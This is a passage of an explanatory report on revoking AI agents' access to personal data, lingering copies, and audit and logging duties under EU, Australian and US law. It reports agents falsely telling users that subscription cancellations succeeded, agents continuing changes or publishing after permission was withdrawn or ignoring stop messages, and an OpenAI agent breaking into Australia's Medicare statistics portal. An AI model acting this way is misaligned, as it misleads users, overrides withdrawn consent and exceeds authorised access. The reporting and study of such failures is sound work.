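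Whether an access token still works after access is revoked depends on how the email service checks it. Self-contained tokens carry their own scope and expiry time, so the mail server can accept them without contacting the authorisation server. Revoking one may have no effect until it expires, unless the email service has built a way to notify its mail servers. Other tokens are only reference numbers, and the mail server has to check with the authorisation server what each one permits, so revocation takes effect at the next request.

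For example, an email service issues a self-contained token at 10:00 that lasts 60 minutes, and its mail servers don't check whether the token has since been revoked. The user disconnects the agent at 10:12. The agent reads the inbox every five minutes, so it can make nine more reads between 10:15 and 10:55. At 11:00 the token expires, the agent's provider asks for a new one, and the authorisation server refuses. Each read can return many messages, so nine reads may be enough to copy a lot of mail.

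A careful provider would stop at 10:12, because the standard forbids it to use the token once the email service has confirmed the cancellation. The extra reads can still happen if part of the provider's system has its own copy of the token and has not received notice of the cancellation. They can also happen if the user disconnects the agent on her email service's settings page instead, because the provider may then find out only when it tries to renew the token.

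The email service can reduce the delay in several ways. The table keeps the same agent and the same click at 10:12.

| Design | Reads after 10:12 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, never rechecked | 9 | One renewal an hour |
| 10-minute token, last renewed at 10:10 | 1 | Six renewals an hour |
| 5-minute token, last renewed at 10:10 | 0 | Twelve renewals an hour |
| 60-minute token, checked at every read | 0 | A query to the authorisation server at every read, and no access while that server is down |
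| Token that allows three reads | 0 here, and never more than 3 | Four renewals an hour |

When a token works until it expires, the number of requests an agent can make after access is revoked is at most its request rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. If access is revoked at 10:12 and the token expires at 11:00, an agent making one request a second could make about 2,880 more requests. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) argues that designers chose these token lifetimes with human users in mind, and that an agent's speed should count as a security risk in its own right.

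Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated software that made 100 requests per unit of time. After revocation, it made 6,000 more requests when its token lasted 60 units, 500 when the issuer broadcast the revocation and the message took five units to arrive, and 50 when each credential allowed only 50 requests. These results follow almost directly from the settings and do not measure any real service. A request limit applies to each credential separately, so ten sub-agents with 50 requests each could still make 500.

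Checking every request with the issuer adds a short delay. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) treats this delay as acceptable in most cases, since nearly every service is online anyway. That seems right for mailboxes and health records. A language model often takes seconds to generate its next step, so the user would hardly notice a check that takes a fraction of a second. Most of the extra work falls on the record holder, which has to answer all the queries.

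### What revocation leaves behind

Even an instant revocation only stops the agent from reading more data. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app from ChatGPT does not automatically delete existing chats, saved files or memories. Copies of the data can remain, and so can other ways into the account.

| What remains | Can someone delete or close it? | How could anyone check? |
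|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords and open sessions | Yes, if the user changes the password and signs out of all devices | The site's list of active sessions, if it has one |
| Agent memory | Yes for separate entries; facts merged into a summary are harder to find | The user can read the memory that the provider shows her, but only an inspection of its systems would reveal other copies |
| Search indexes | Yes, by deleting the entries or the whole index | A test search gives a hint; an inspection is more reliable |
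| Sub-agents with their own credentials | Yes, if the provider kept a list of them; otherwise their access may last until it expires | The record holder's access log shows any later requests |
| Other companies' copies | Only those companies can delete them | Usually only by taking their word for it |
| Logs | Yes, though providers keep some for security or as evidence | An inspection |
| Backups | Usually only when the provider overwrites them on schedule | Restore a backup and see whether the data returns |
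| Trained models | Reliably only by retraining without the data or deleting the model | No conclusive test exists |

An agent can reach the same mailbox through a token or a browser session. If the user disconnects her email app but the agent's browser is still signed in to webmail, the agent can keep reading her email. Changing her password does not always stop this, because some sites leave existing sessions open until the user ends them.

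When an agent fetches an email, it usually puts a copy in the conversation. When Claude fetches data from Gmail, Drive or Calendar, Anthropic stores it with the chat, and the user deletes it by deleting that chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Under OpenAI's rules for Google apps, the company schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons.

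Deleting a chat or a memory does not disconnect the account, so the user should disconnect the account before deleting anything. Otherwise, the agent may collect the same data again.

Some products copy documents into a search index in advance, often as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Deleting the original document does not necessarily remove its embeddings. When an organisation's administrator disconnects an indexing connector from Mistral's assistant, the company schedules the index for deletion, according to Mistral AI's *How can I control or delete data connected to third party tools*. Mistral's live connectors keep no index. At OpenAI, an index that a workplace administrator manages can keep synchronising for other employees after one of them disconnects her own account.

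Agent memory is harder to clean because the agent builds on what it stores. Jenkins and colleagues note that it is difficult to separate an agent's stored experiences from the information it needs to keep working. For example, an agent might turn the scan report into a rule to "book ground-floor rooms". If the provider deletes the report, the rule remains and may contain no record of where it came from.

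Navaie proposes a single deletion process that covers all these copies. Each item in memory would carry a purpose and an expiry date. Deleting it would trigger deletion from transcripts, summaries, embeddings, caches, analytics and partner companies' tools, and the user would get a receipt once all of them had confirmed. Deletion from backups would come later, and the provider would have to delete the item again if it restored a backup. Navaie acknowledges the added overhead, since the software has to keep retrying when a system is slow or offline. The receipt would be better evidence than a settings page, but it would show only that each system on the list had reported success, and would not cover a copy that the provider had forgotten to list.

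An agent may say it has finished a job when it has not. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could cancel subscriptions despite obstacles such as an exit survey or an offer to pause. The agents failed to cancel in 440 obstructed runs, and in 184 of these they told the user that they had succeeded. Small open models produced most of the false reports, including 108 from a single model. A user who asks her agent to disconnect itself or delete her data should still check the settings page.

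Personal data is hardest to remove once a model has been trained on it. OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, but it may train on conversations that users submit as feedback, text they paste in themselves, and Google data that appears in ChatGPT's responses. Switching off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting keeps app data out of training even if it appears in a conversation. If the setting is on, an answer that quotes an email about the user's knee could become training data.

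A trained model contains no separate record of an email it was trained on. Training on the email slightly changed a huge set of numbers that millions of other texts also changed. Retraining the model without the email removes its effect, but can take as much computation as the original training. Methods known as unlearning need less computation and adjust the finished model so that it stops reproducing the text. Even if testers then try many prompts and none brings the text back, they cannot prove that no prompt would.

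### Why a withdrawal may not reach every agent

Companies can only delete copies or stop work if they know that the user has withdrawn consent. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when agents delegate work, another agent may carry on as if consent still applied, and companies further down the chain may already have stored the data. In their example, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries a different restaurant, but the first one still has the address.

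EU law requires the provider to notify recipients when it erases data, but the provider needs a technical way to reach them. Suppose the knee agent has one sub-agent comparing surgeons and another filing the insurance claim when the user revokes the main agent's access. The revocation can fail to reach them for several reasons:

- Nothing may link their credentials to the main agent's. OAuth has a standard procedure for exchanging one token for another, but it does not require a lasting link between the two. As *ResidualAuth* (2026) explains, whether cancelling the original also cancels the new token depends on the particular service.
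- The issuer may not know that their credentials exist. Some token designs let an agent make a narrower token from its own without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the standards body the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation down such chains a "largely unsolved" problem.
- The work may no longer need a credential. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a system that has acknowledged a request to stop, cancelled the token and shut down the program. A queue has already accepted a message, however, so a remote worker can still complete the task. The user's insurance claim could go out in this way after she had disconnected everything.

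The main agent protocols do not solve this. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another. Zhu and Wang point out that cancelling a task under either protocol only requests the other system's cooperation, and that system may acknowledge the request while some of the work continues. They consider this unavoidable for remote work, some of which may already be impossible to stop.

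Shutting down everything the main agent started could also do harm, because a sub-agent may work for several people. If the woman and her sister use the same appointment-booking agent, ending one sister's permission should not cancel the other's appointment. The system therefore has to record whose permission each piece of work depends on.

### Do agents stop when told that permission has ended?

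Two 2026 studies tested whether agents obey a revocation message that reaches them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gave five models 18 tasks that involved changing records on a service. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the experiment withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and others had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agents then made an unauthorised change.

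| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the runs. A notice worked almost perfectly for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. After the change, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in only 12. Sending agents a withdrawal is therefore much more reliable than posting it where they can look it up. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, no notice could have arrived in time because the agent had sent its change together with its preparation.

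*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports much worse results with older models. The agents were reading routine information from a server, such as free disk space, when a message told them to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the message when it appeared in a command's output. When it appeared in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

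The studies' results probably differ because of both the models and the instructions. Santos-Grueiro used newer models and told them beforehand that permission could lapse, while Munirathinam's agents were only given a task. A provider that wants its agent to respect withdrawals should therefore put the rule in the agent's standing instructions, but should not rely on this alone. Munirathinam also tested six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, and the agents stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120 runs. When the software around the model ended the run as soon as the stop message appeared, all 120 runs stopped, as the design guaranteed.

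The service that receives the agent's request can enforce a withdrawal too. In one part of Santos-Grueiro's study, agents had to fix software bugs and then publish the result, but their permission to publish had ended without notice. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published anyway in all 12 runs where the service did not check permission. When it did check, it blocked every attempt, and in 11 of 12 runs the agents switched to an alternative that their instructions allowed, so enforcing a withdrawal need not make the whole task fail.

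Existing products do not always make such checks. Santos-Grueiro lists 17 flaws, since fixed, that let agent products act beyond an approval or after the facts behind it had changed. In OpenClaw, for example, an action waiting in a queue could still run after the owner had tightened the rules. The study covers changes to records, not reading. A service can refuse a late booking, but no later check can undo the reading of an email by the agent's provider, so for personal data the check has to come before the read.

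### Which remedies exist and which are proposals

#### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

When an agent signs in as the user, the record holder cannot easily block one without blocking the other. A credential that identifies both the user and the agent would let a clinic cancel the agent's access without signing the patient out, and see which of them had opened a record. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites a research design that separates the two identities in this way.

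Companies can already buy part of this. Blycha and colleagues name Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as one of the platforms that identify workplace agents and manage them over their lifetime. It doesn't help a consumer whose agent uses her saved login or controls her screen, because the agent's access looks like her own to the record holder.

#### Short-lived permissions for a single task

Short-lived access tokens are common, but permissions limited to one task are much rarer because record holders tend to define scopes broadly. The AEPD advises organisations to limit how long an agent's credentials last and to let elevated permissions expire automatically.

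*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes "heartbeat" credentials for sub-agents. The main agent must keep proving that it is still active, and its sub-agents lose their access soon after the proofs stop. This limits how long a forgotten sub-agent can keep working, but the design is still at the research stage.

Santos-Grueiro built a prototype whose permissions cover one exact action, expire, and work only once. Compared with a simpler check, it added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. This delay is a smaller obstacle than getting each record holder to change its own service. The prototype also protects only the actions that pass through it.

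#### Revocation broadcasts

Broadcasting alerts is the most mature way to make a withdrawal reach several companies. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final standards that let services alert one another immediately when a session ends or an account's security changes. It named Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that had already adopted them. The standard for sessions, Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (2025), covers "human or robotic users", so services can apply it to agents. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets the minimum features that different companies' products need to exchange these alerts.

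Revocation alerts are sent only between services that have agreed to exchange them. A bank may well agree, but a small clinic may not, and an agent that made its own tokens for sub-agents would still have to pass the alert on. The alerts also cover only access, so a company that receives one can close the agent's session and still keep every record the agent has already sent it.

#### Consent records that travel with the data

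Recipients could act on a withdrawal more easily if the conditions of use were attached to the data. The scan report would reach the insurer with a machine-readable record of what the insurer may use it for, when that permission ends, and where to check whether consent is still valid. Navaie's labels for purpose and expiry would do this inside one provider's system. Blycha and colleagues would go further by extending their proposed register of agents to data sets and attaching legal terms to each set. They list practical testing as an open question.

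These ideas are still mostly proposals, and they would not stop a recipient who can read the scan report from copying it without the record. The record would help honest companies keep track of their obligations, but contracts and regulators would still be needed to deal with dishonest ones.

#### Proof that everything has stopped

Zhu and Wang propose a certificate showing that an agent's revoked permission can no longer have new effects. Each service involved would block further work under that permission, account for work it had already accepted, and sign a statement. Software would then combine the statements and report that the work has stopped, that it has not stopped, or that its status cannot be determined.

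The third result is useful because it stops a system from treating a lack of response as success. It could be common, since an ordinary website cannot supply a statement if it offers no way to block or query an agent's pending work. Zhu and Wang's software gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, but none involved a real outside provider. The certificate would not affect existing copies of the data.

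#### The AEPD's consent life cycle

The AEPD suggests that organisations consider managing consent as a life cycle instead of a single event. A person could change her choices at any time, revoke consent for some processing, or restrict what particular services do with her data, even if a task draws on sources that belong to several organisations. The AEPD does not specify a technology for this. It ties the idea to traceability, which means the organisation can follow each piece of data from its source and knows who used it, when, for what purpose and on what legal ground.

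Under such a system, the woman with the injured knee could tell the provider to stop using her scan report but keep her appointment. The provider would have to find every copy of the report, everything the agent had derived from it, and every sub-agent still working with it. Controls now on the market fall well short of this. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who disconnect an app to review their conversations, files and memories separately, and to check the other company's account controls. The user therefore has to trace her data herself, although the provider is much better placed to do it.

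## Audit duties in law and in regulators' guidance

The woman with the injured knee can find out where her scan report went only if someone kept a record. An agent system is auditable if someone can later establish from its audit trail what data the agent accessed, on whose behalf, when, why and under what permission. That person might be the woman, a regulator or a judge, so the record is of limited use if only the provider's engineers can interpret it.

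People often confuse auditability with three other things, and a provider can offer all three without it.

| | In the knee example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A privacy policy tells her that the agent may read health records | Whether it read hers, and when |
| Explainability | The provider can explain why the agent preferred one surgeon | Which records the agent opened on the way to that choice |
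| Security logging | A log shows that a token opened her mailbox at 10:15 | Why the agent opened it, and whether she had agreed to that |
| Auditability | Linked records show the access, the task it served and the consent behind it | Nothing, if the records are complete and an outsider can check them |

Few of the rules below mention AI agents, and their legal force varies. Breaking a binding law can lead to fines or lawsuits. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law or what the regulator recommends, and a company may comply with the law in some other way. A signal of intent, such as a government's promise to introduce a bill, does not yet create any obligations.

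### European Union

#### Proof of compliance and consent (binding law)

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that when someone sues a controller for compensation, the controller bears the burden of proving that its security measures were appropriate.

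Article 7(1) likewise requires the controller to be able to prove consent. The EDPB's guidelines on consent suggest that an online service keep information about the session in which the person consented, a description of the consent process at that time, and a copy of what the person was shown. Pointing out that the website is correctly set up is not enough. The controller should keep this proof for as long as it processes the data, and afterwards only for as long as a legal duty or possible legal claim strictly requires.

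An access token proves much less. The email service's records may show that it issued a token to the agent provider in Madrid at 9:04 on Monday, but not what the provider had told the woman about her health data. The provider therefore needs a separate record of the consent screen, including which version she saw.

#### Records of processing (binding law)

Article 30 of the GDPR requires controllers to keep a written record of their processing. The record must include the purposes, the categories of people and data, the categories of recipients, transfers outside the EU and, where possible, deletion periods and security measures. A processor keeps a shorter record of the work it does for each controller. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from some of this, but the exemption does not cover sensitive data, so a small company whose agent reads medical files needs a record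 of that processing.

This record is closer to an inventory than to a log. An entry might state that the provider uses health data to arrange appointments and sends it to clinics and insurers, but it would not mention the woman or her scan report. The regulator can demand to see the record, but the woman has no right to see it.

A missing record does not entitle a person to have their data deleted. In *UZ v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), an asylum seeker argued that the German migration office had processed his file unlawfully because its records were incomplete. The Court of Justice held that a breach of Article 30 does not by itself make the processing unlawful for the purposes of erasure. The regulator can still penalise the controller for the breach.

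Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor must give the controller the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and must allow audits and inspections. A company that uses a supplier's language model can therefore demand evidence from the supplier, if the supplier is a processor. Article 33 requires controllers to document every personal data breach, even one too minor to report. If the agent sends the scan report to the wrong surgeon, the provider must record what happened, the effects and what it did about them.

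#### *Pankki S* and the right to see log data (binding law)

The Court of Justice decided in *Pankki S* (2023) how much access people have to the logs of who looked at their data. The case concerned a man in Finland who was both an employee and a customer of the bank Pankki S. He learned that other employees had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank explained that it had been investigating a possible conflict of interest, but refused to name the employees.

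The court made three points that matter here:

1. The right of access applied to his request even though the bank had looked at the data before the GDPR took effect, because he asked afterwards.
2. He was entitled to know when the bank had consulted his data and why.
3. He was not generally entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. He could get them only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the employees' own rights also counted.

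The woman in Madrid can use this judgment to ask the agent provider when its agent opened her records and for what purpose. She can also ask her clinic when someone used her login, though the clinic may not know that the user was software.

The court protected the employees' names because they are personal data too. That reason doesn't apply to software, so a provider would struggle to justify refusing to tell her which agent or sub-agent opened the scan report, though no court has yet decided the point.

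The judgment concerned a log that the bank already had and did not establish what a controller must log. A provider with poor logs therefore has less to hand over, but it would have to argue that those logs still satisfy Article 5(2), which is hard to do for medical records.

#### The AEPD's measures for agents (guidance)

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, goes into more detail than the GDPR. Under the heading of agent control by design, it recommends traceability, mechanisms for repeatability, and management of identity, authentication and privileges. None of these measures is compulsory in itself, but an organisation in Spain that ignores them should be ready to explain what it did instead.

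Traceability requires a map of the data flows, because nobody can follow a scan report through systems they have not identified. In the knee example, the map would run from the clinic's portal to the agent, then to the model supplier and the memory store, and from there to the surgeon directories, the specialist and the insurer. The map shows the routes the report could take, and a log of each transfer shows which ones it took.

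The record holder's log is useful only if it identifies which agent accessed the data. It shows only the user's name unless the agent and each sub-agent have their own credentials.

Repeatability means an auditor can run a decision again and get the same result. The AEPD lists non-repeatable behaviour among agents' vulnerabilities. To reconstruct why the agent booked one surgeon and not another, an auditor would need at least the model version, the agent's instructions, the contents of its memory at that moment and the results its tools returned. If the provider has since replaced the model, the same request may produce a different booking. The AEPD therefore also recommends tightly controlling updates and running "golden" tests, which are fixed test cases with known correct results.

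The guide also includes measures that reduce what an auditor can see, such as strict retention periods and selective logging, because an agent's logs are themselves a large store of personal data.

#### The AI Act's logging duties (binding law, not yet applicable)

The EU's AI Act contains a more direct logging duty, but only for high-risk systems. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using it monitor how it works. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

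The AI Act mostly does not specify what logs must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

These duties were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, the amendment postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

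The knee agent is probably not a high-risk system. The listed high-risk uses include assessing who qualifies for public health services, scoring people's creditworthiness, and pricing health insurance. An agent that books an appointment for its user does none of these, although it may deal with an organisation whose own system does.

#### The European Data Protection Board (guidance)

The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models covers training and whether a finished model contains personal data, rather than agents, but its treatment of missing evidence is relevant to audits. If a company describes its model as anonymous and a regulator cannot confirm this from the documentation, the regulator may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Under the same approach, a regulator could reach that conclusion about an agent provider that promised to keep health data out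 of memory but had no records to support this.

The Irish regulator plans to keep assessing agents with its European counterparts, but this does not commit the EDPB to issuing guidelines on audit trails.

### Australia

#### Compliance practices under APP 1.2 (binding law, with guidance)

Australia's Privacy Act has no direct equivalent of the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance. The closest provision is APP 1.2, under which an organisation must do what is reasonable to set up internal processes that keep it within the privacy principles and let it handle complaints.

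The duty is binding but general, and the OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 open and transparent management of personal information* gives some of the detail. It lists audit trails as an example of the security systems an organisation should consider, and says the organisation "could consider" recording the steps it has taken to comply. So an organisation does not automatically break the law by having no audit trail.

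What counts as reasonable depends on the sensitivity and amount of the information, the harm that mishandling could cause, the organisation's size and resources, and practical matters such as cost. Inconvenience does not excuse an organisation from taking a step unless the burden is excessive in the circumstances. An agent provider whose product opens medical records and bank accounts would therefore have a weak argument for not logging access, even if the provider is fairly small.

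The woman in Sydney may also have more trouble seeing the log than she would in Madrid, because the Privacy Act gives her access only to personal information "about" her. A journalist once asked the telephone company Telstra for the network data connected with his mobile phone, and a tribunal considered some of it to be about Telstra's service instead of about him. The Full Federal Court confirmed in 2017 that the words "about an individual" do limit the right of access. A log entry recording that the agent opened her prescription is surely about her, but one recording that a server handled a request at 10:15 may not be.

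A binding privacy code also requires federal agencies to assess the privacy impact of high-risk projects, publish a register of those assessments and keep a record of the personal information they hold.

#### Records under the Consumer Data Right (binding law)

The Consumer Data Right has much more specific rules. Accredited businesses must keep records of consents, including any changes or withdrawals, and of the data they collect and how they use it. Banks must record authorisations and the data they disclose. Both must keep each record for six years, and customers can ask for copies of many of them.

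If the Sydney user's agent obtains her bank data through this scheme, she can therefore compare the bank's records with those of the accredited business. She gets neither set of records if the agent signs in with her banking password instead.

#### Disclosure of automated decisions (binding law from 10 December 2026)

New rules on automated decisions, APP 1.7 to 1.9, take effect on 10 December 2026. An organisation must add information to its privacy policy if all of the following are true:

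- It has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The policy then has to list the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it substantially contributes to. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the rule covers decisions made after it takes effect, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

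The OAIC reads the rule broadly in guidance it published on 30 September with its *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that, on the OAIC's reading, even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count as a computer program. The rule still covers a decision that a human approves if that person relies heavily on the program. One of the OAIC's examples is a bank whose loan officer nearly always follows the software's risk score.

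Decisions include refusals and failures to act, and they count whether they help or harm the person. The effect must be more than trivial, and it can depend on who the person is. Losing a rideshare account may inconvenience one customer but keep another from getting to medical appointments.

The organisation that uses the program for its decisions is normally responsible, even if another company supplies the software. An employer that lets its managers draft performance assessments with an AI chat tool has "arranged for" the tool if those assessments determine promotions. The insurer in the knee example is an easy case, because the OAIC also describes an insurance company whose program determines whether to reject claims.

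The agent provider's position is less clear. Its agent chooses a specialist, and the OAIC considers access to health care a significant interest. The woman could also lose money if the agent fails to file her insurance claim in time. But she asked the agent to arrange the treatment, and the provider could argue that the decision was hers and that it only supplied the tool. This argument is stronger if the agent shows her three surgeons and she picks one. If the agent books one itself while she is at work, a cautious provider would disclose the practice in its privacy policy, which takes only a few lines.

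The disclosure does not replace an audit trail, because a policy could truthfully state that the agent uses health information to choose medical providers without telling the woman which records it used for her own booking. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) says the rule is meant to help people use rights they have elsewhere, such as those under anti-discrimination law or the insurance industry's code of practice. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers, the new rule does not itself give people a general right to human review.

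#### The OAIC's notice powers (binding law)

The 2024 amendments also made deficient privacy policies easier to punish. The OAIC can now issue infringement notices, which impose a fine without a court case, and compliance notices, which set out what an organisation must fix. Neely (2026) writes in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* that a policy lacking required content could draw a penalty of up to A$66,000, even without a data breach or a complaint.

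Neely also describes the OAIC's first sweep of privacy policies, which covered about 60 organisations that collect information in person, such as pharmacies and car rental firms. A significant proportion did not comply. On 3 December, a week before the rules on automated decisions were due to start, the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued infringement and compliance notices for the first time.

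### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody told the responsible agency for almost three months. OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending, not on behalf of a patient or any other member of the public. The incident therefore doesn't raise the usual questions about a user's consent, but it shows who holds the evidence when an agent enters a system it should not.

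#### What the agent did

The break-in happened on 18 June UTC, between about 4am and 5am on 19 June in Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models normally have. It first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, operates the site.

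There the agent found that it could make the server follow instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI, it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. Information Age reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, other personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

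#### How the news reached the government

OpenAI did not notice the break-in at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the agency four weeks later.

| Date in Canberra | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the incident internally |
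| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email during a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 14 September | The agency begins to check whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have been told by about this date |

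Both OpenAI and Services Australia had logs, or could have had them, but the incident came to light through OpenAI's records. These were detailed enough to reconstruct individual commands months later. OpenAI controlled the records of its own agent's actions and decided when to examine them and whom to tell. Services Australia could check the vulnerability itself, but it learned what the agent had done largely from OpenAI's email.

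Existing privacy law probably did not oblige OpenAI to report anything. Australia's data breach scheme requires an organisation to notify the people affected and the OAIC when personal information it holds is compromised and serious harm is likely. OpenAI did not hold the portal's data, and nobody has found that personal information was involved.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September and acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation, and that it should have handled its response better. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new internal measures. These include monitoring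 that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting scheme for such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

#### The review and the planned law (signals of intent)

The committee, which includes members of both major parties, sent the Prime Minister early advice on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them, and that the government immediately review how its own data is protected. The first proposal would deal most directly with the problem in the Medicare case, where only people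 working for OpenAI could find the incident in its records.

The government had meanwhile commissioned its own rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* extends beyond the portal to the government's general readiness for risks from AI. Its subjects include safe development, cooperation with AI companies, reporting duties, criminal law, incident handling and the government's cyber security. Services Australia took part, so the review was not an outside examination of the agency's conduct.

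The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. On reporting, the third recommendation is fairly cautious. It asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. The recommendations also cover:

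- options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such an incident
- closer work with other countries and with the AI companies
- closer cooperation between Australia's AI Safety Institute and its cyber agencies.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that the Albanese government plans to introduce an AI law in 2027. The law would require companies to alert the government quickly to hacks and other serious incidents. Developers would also have to build in security at every stage, let outside experts test their systems and publish their safety plans. A new regulator could impose large fines.

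None of this is law yet, and the announced plan concerns serious safety incidents rather than ordinary access to personal data. If the knee agent read the woman's therapy notes without needing them, its provider would probably not have to report it under such a scheme. Companies can also report only the incidents they detect, and detection took OpenAI up to eight weeks in this case.

### United States

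#### HIPAA's audit controls (binding law)

HIPAA's Security Rule requires clinics, health insurers and their business associates to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. They must also give each user of those systems a unique identifier and regularly review records such as audit logs. The rule sets no format or retention period for the logs themselves, but it requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, such as security policies and records of actions that the rule requires them to document. Many keep their logs for six years too, to be safe.

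A clinic can comply with all this without knowing that an agent accessed a patient's record. If the agent uses the Los Angeles patient's password, the clinic's log shows that the patient signed in and downloaded a scan report. HIPAA does not cover what the agent does with the report afterwards, so the rule does not require the agent provider to log anything.

#### HIPAA's accounting of disclosures (binding law)

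Patients can also ask a clinic or health insurer for an accounting of disclosures, a list of the organisations that received their health information in the previous six years. Each entry normally gives the date, the recipient, the purpose and a brief description of the information.

The exceptions remove most of what a patient would want to know about an agent. The accounting need not include disclosures for treatment, payment or the organisation's own operations, disclosures to the patient herself, or disclosures she authorised in writing. In the knee example, the accounting would leave out the release of the scan report because the clinic released it through the patient's own login. If the clinic had billed the insurer directly, the accounting would leave out that disclosure too.

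Congress tried to close part of this gap in 2009 by telling the health department to extend the accounting to disclosures made through electronic records for treatment, payment and operations. In 2011 the department proposed a rule that would also have let patients see a report of everyone who had opened their electronic file. Health-care organisations objected to the cost and difficulty, and the department never completed the rule. An American patient therefore has a much weaker right to see the log than the bank customer in *Pankki S*.

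#### California's risk assessments (binding law)

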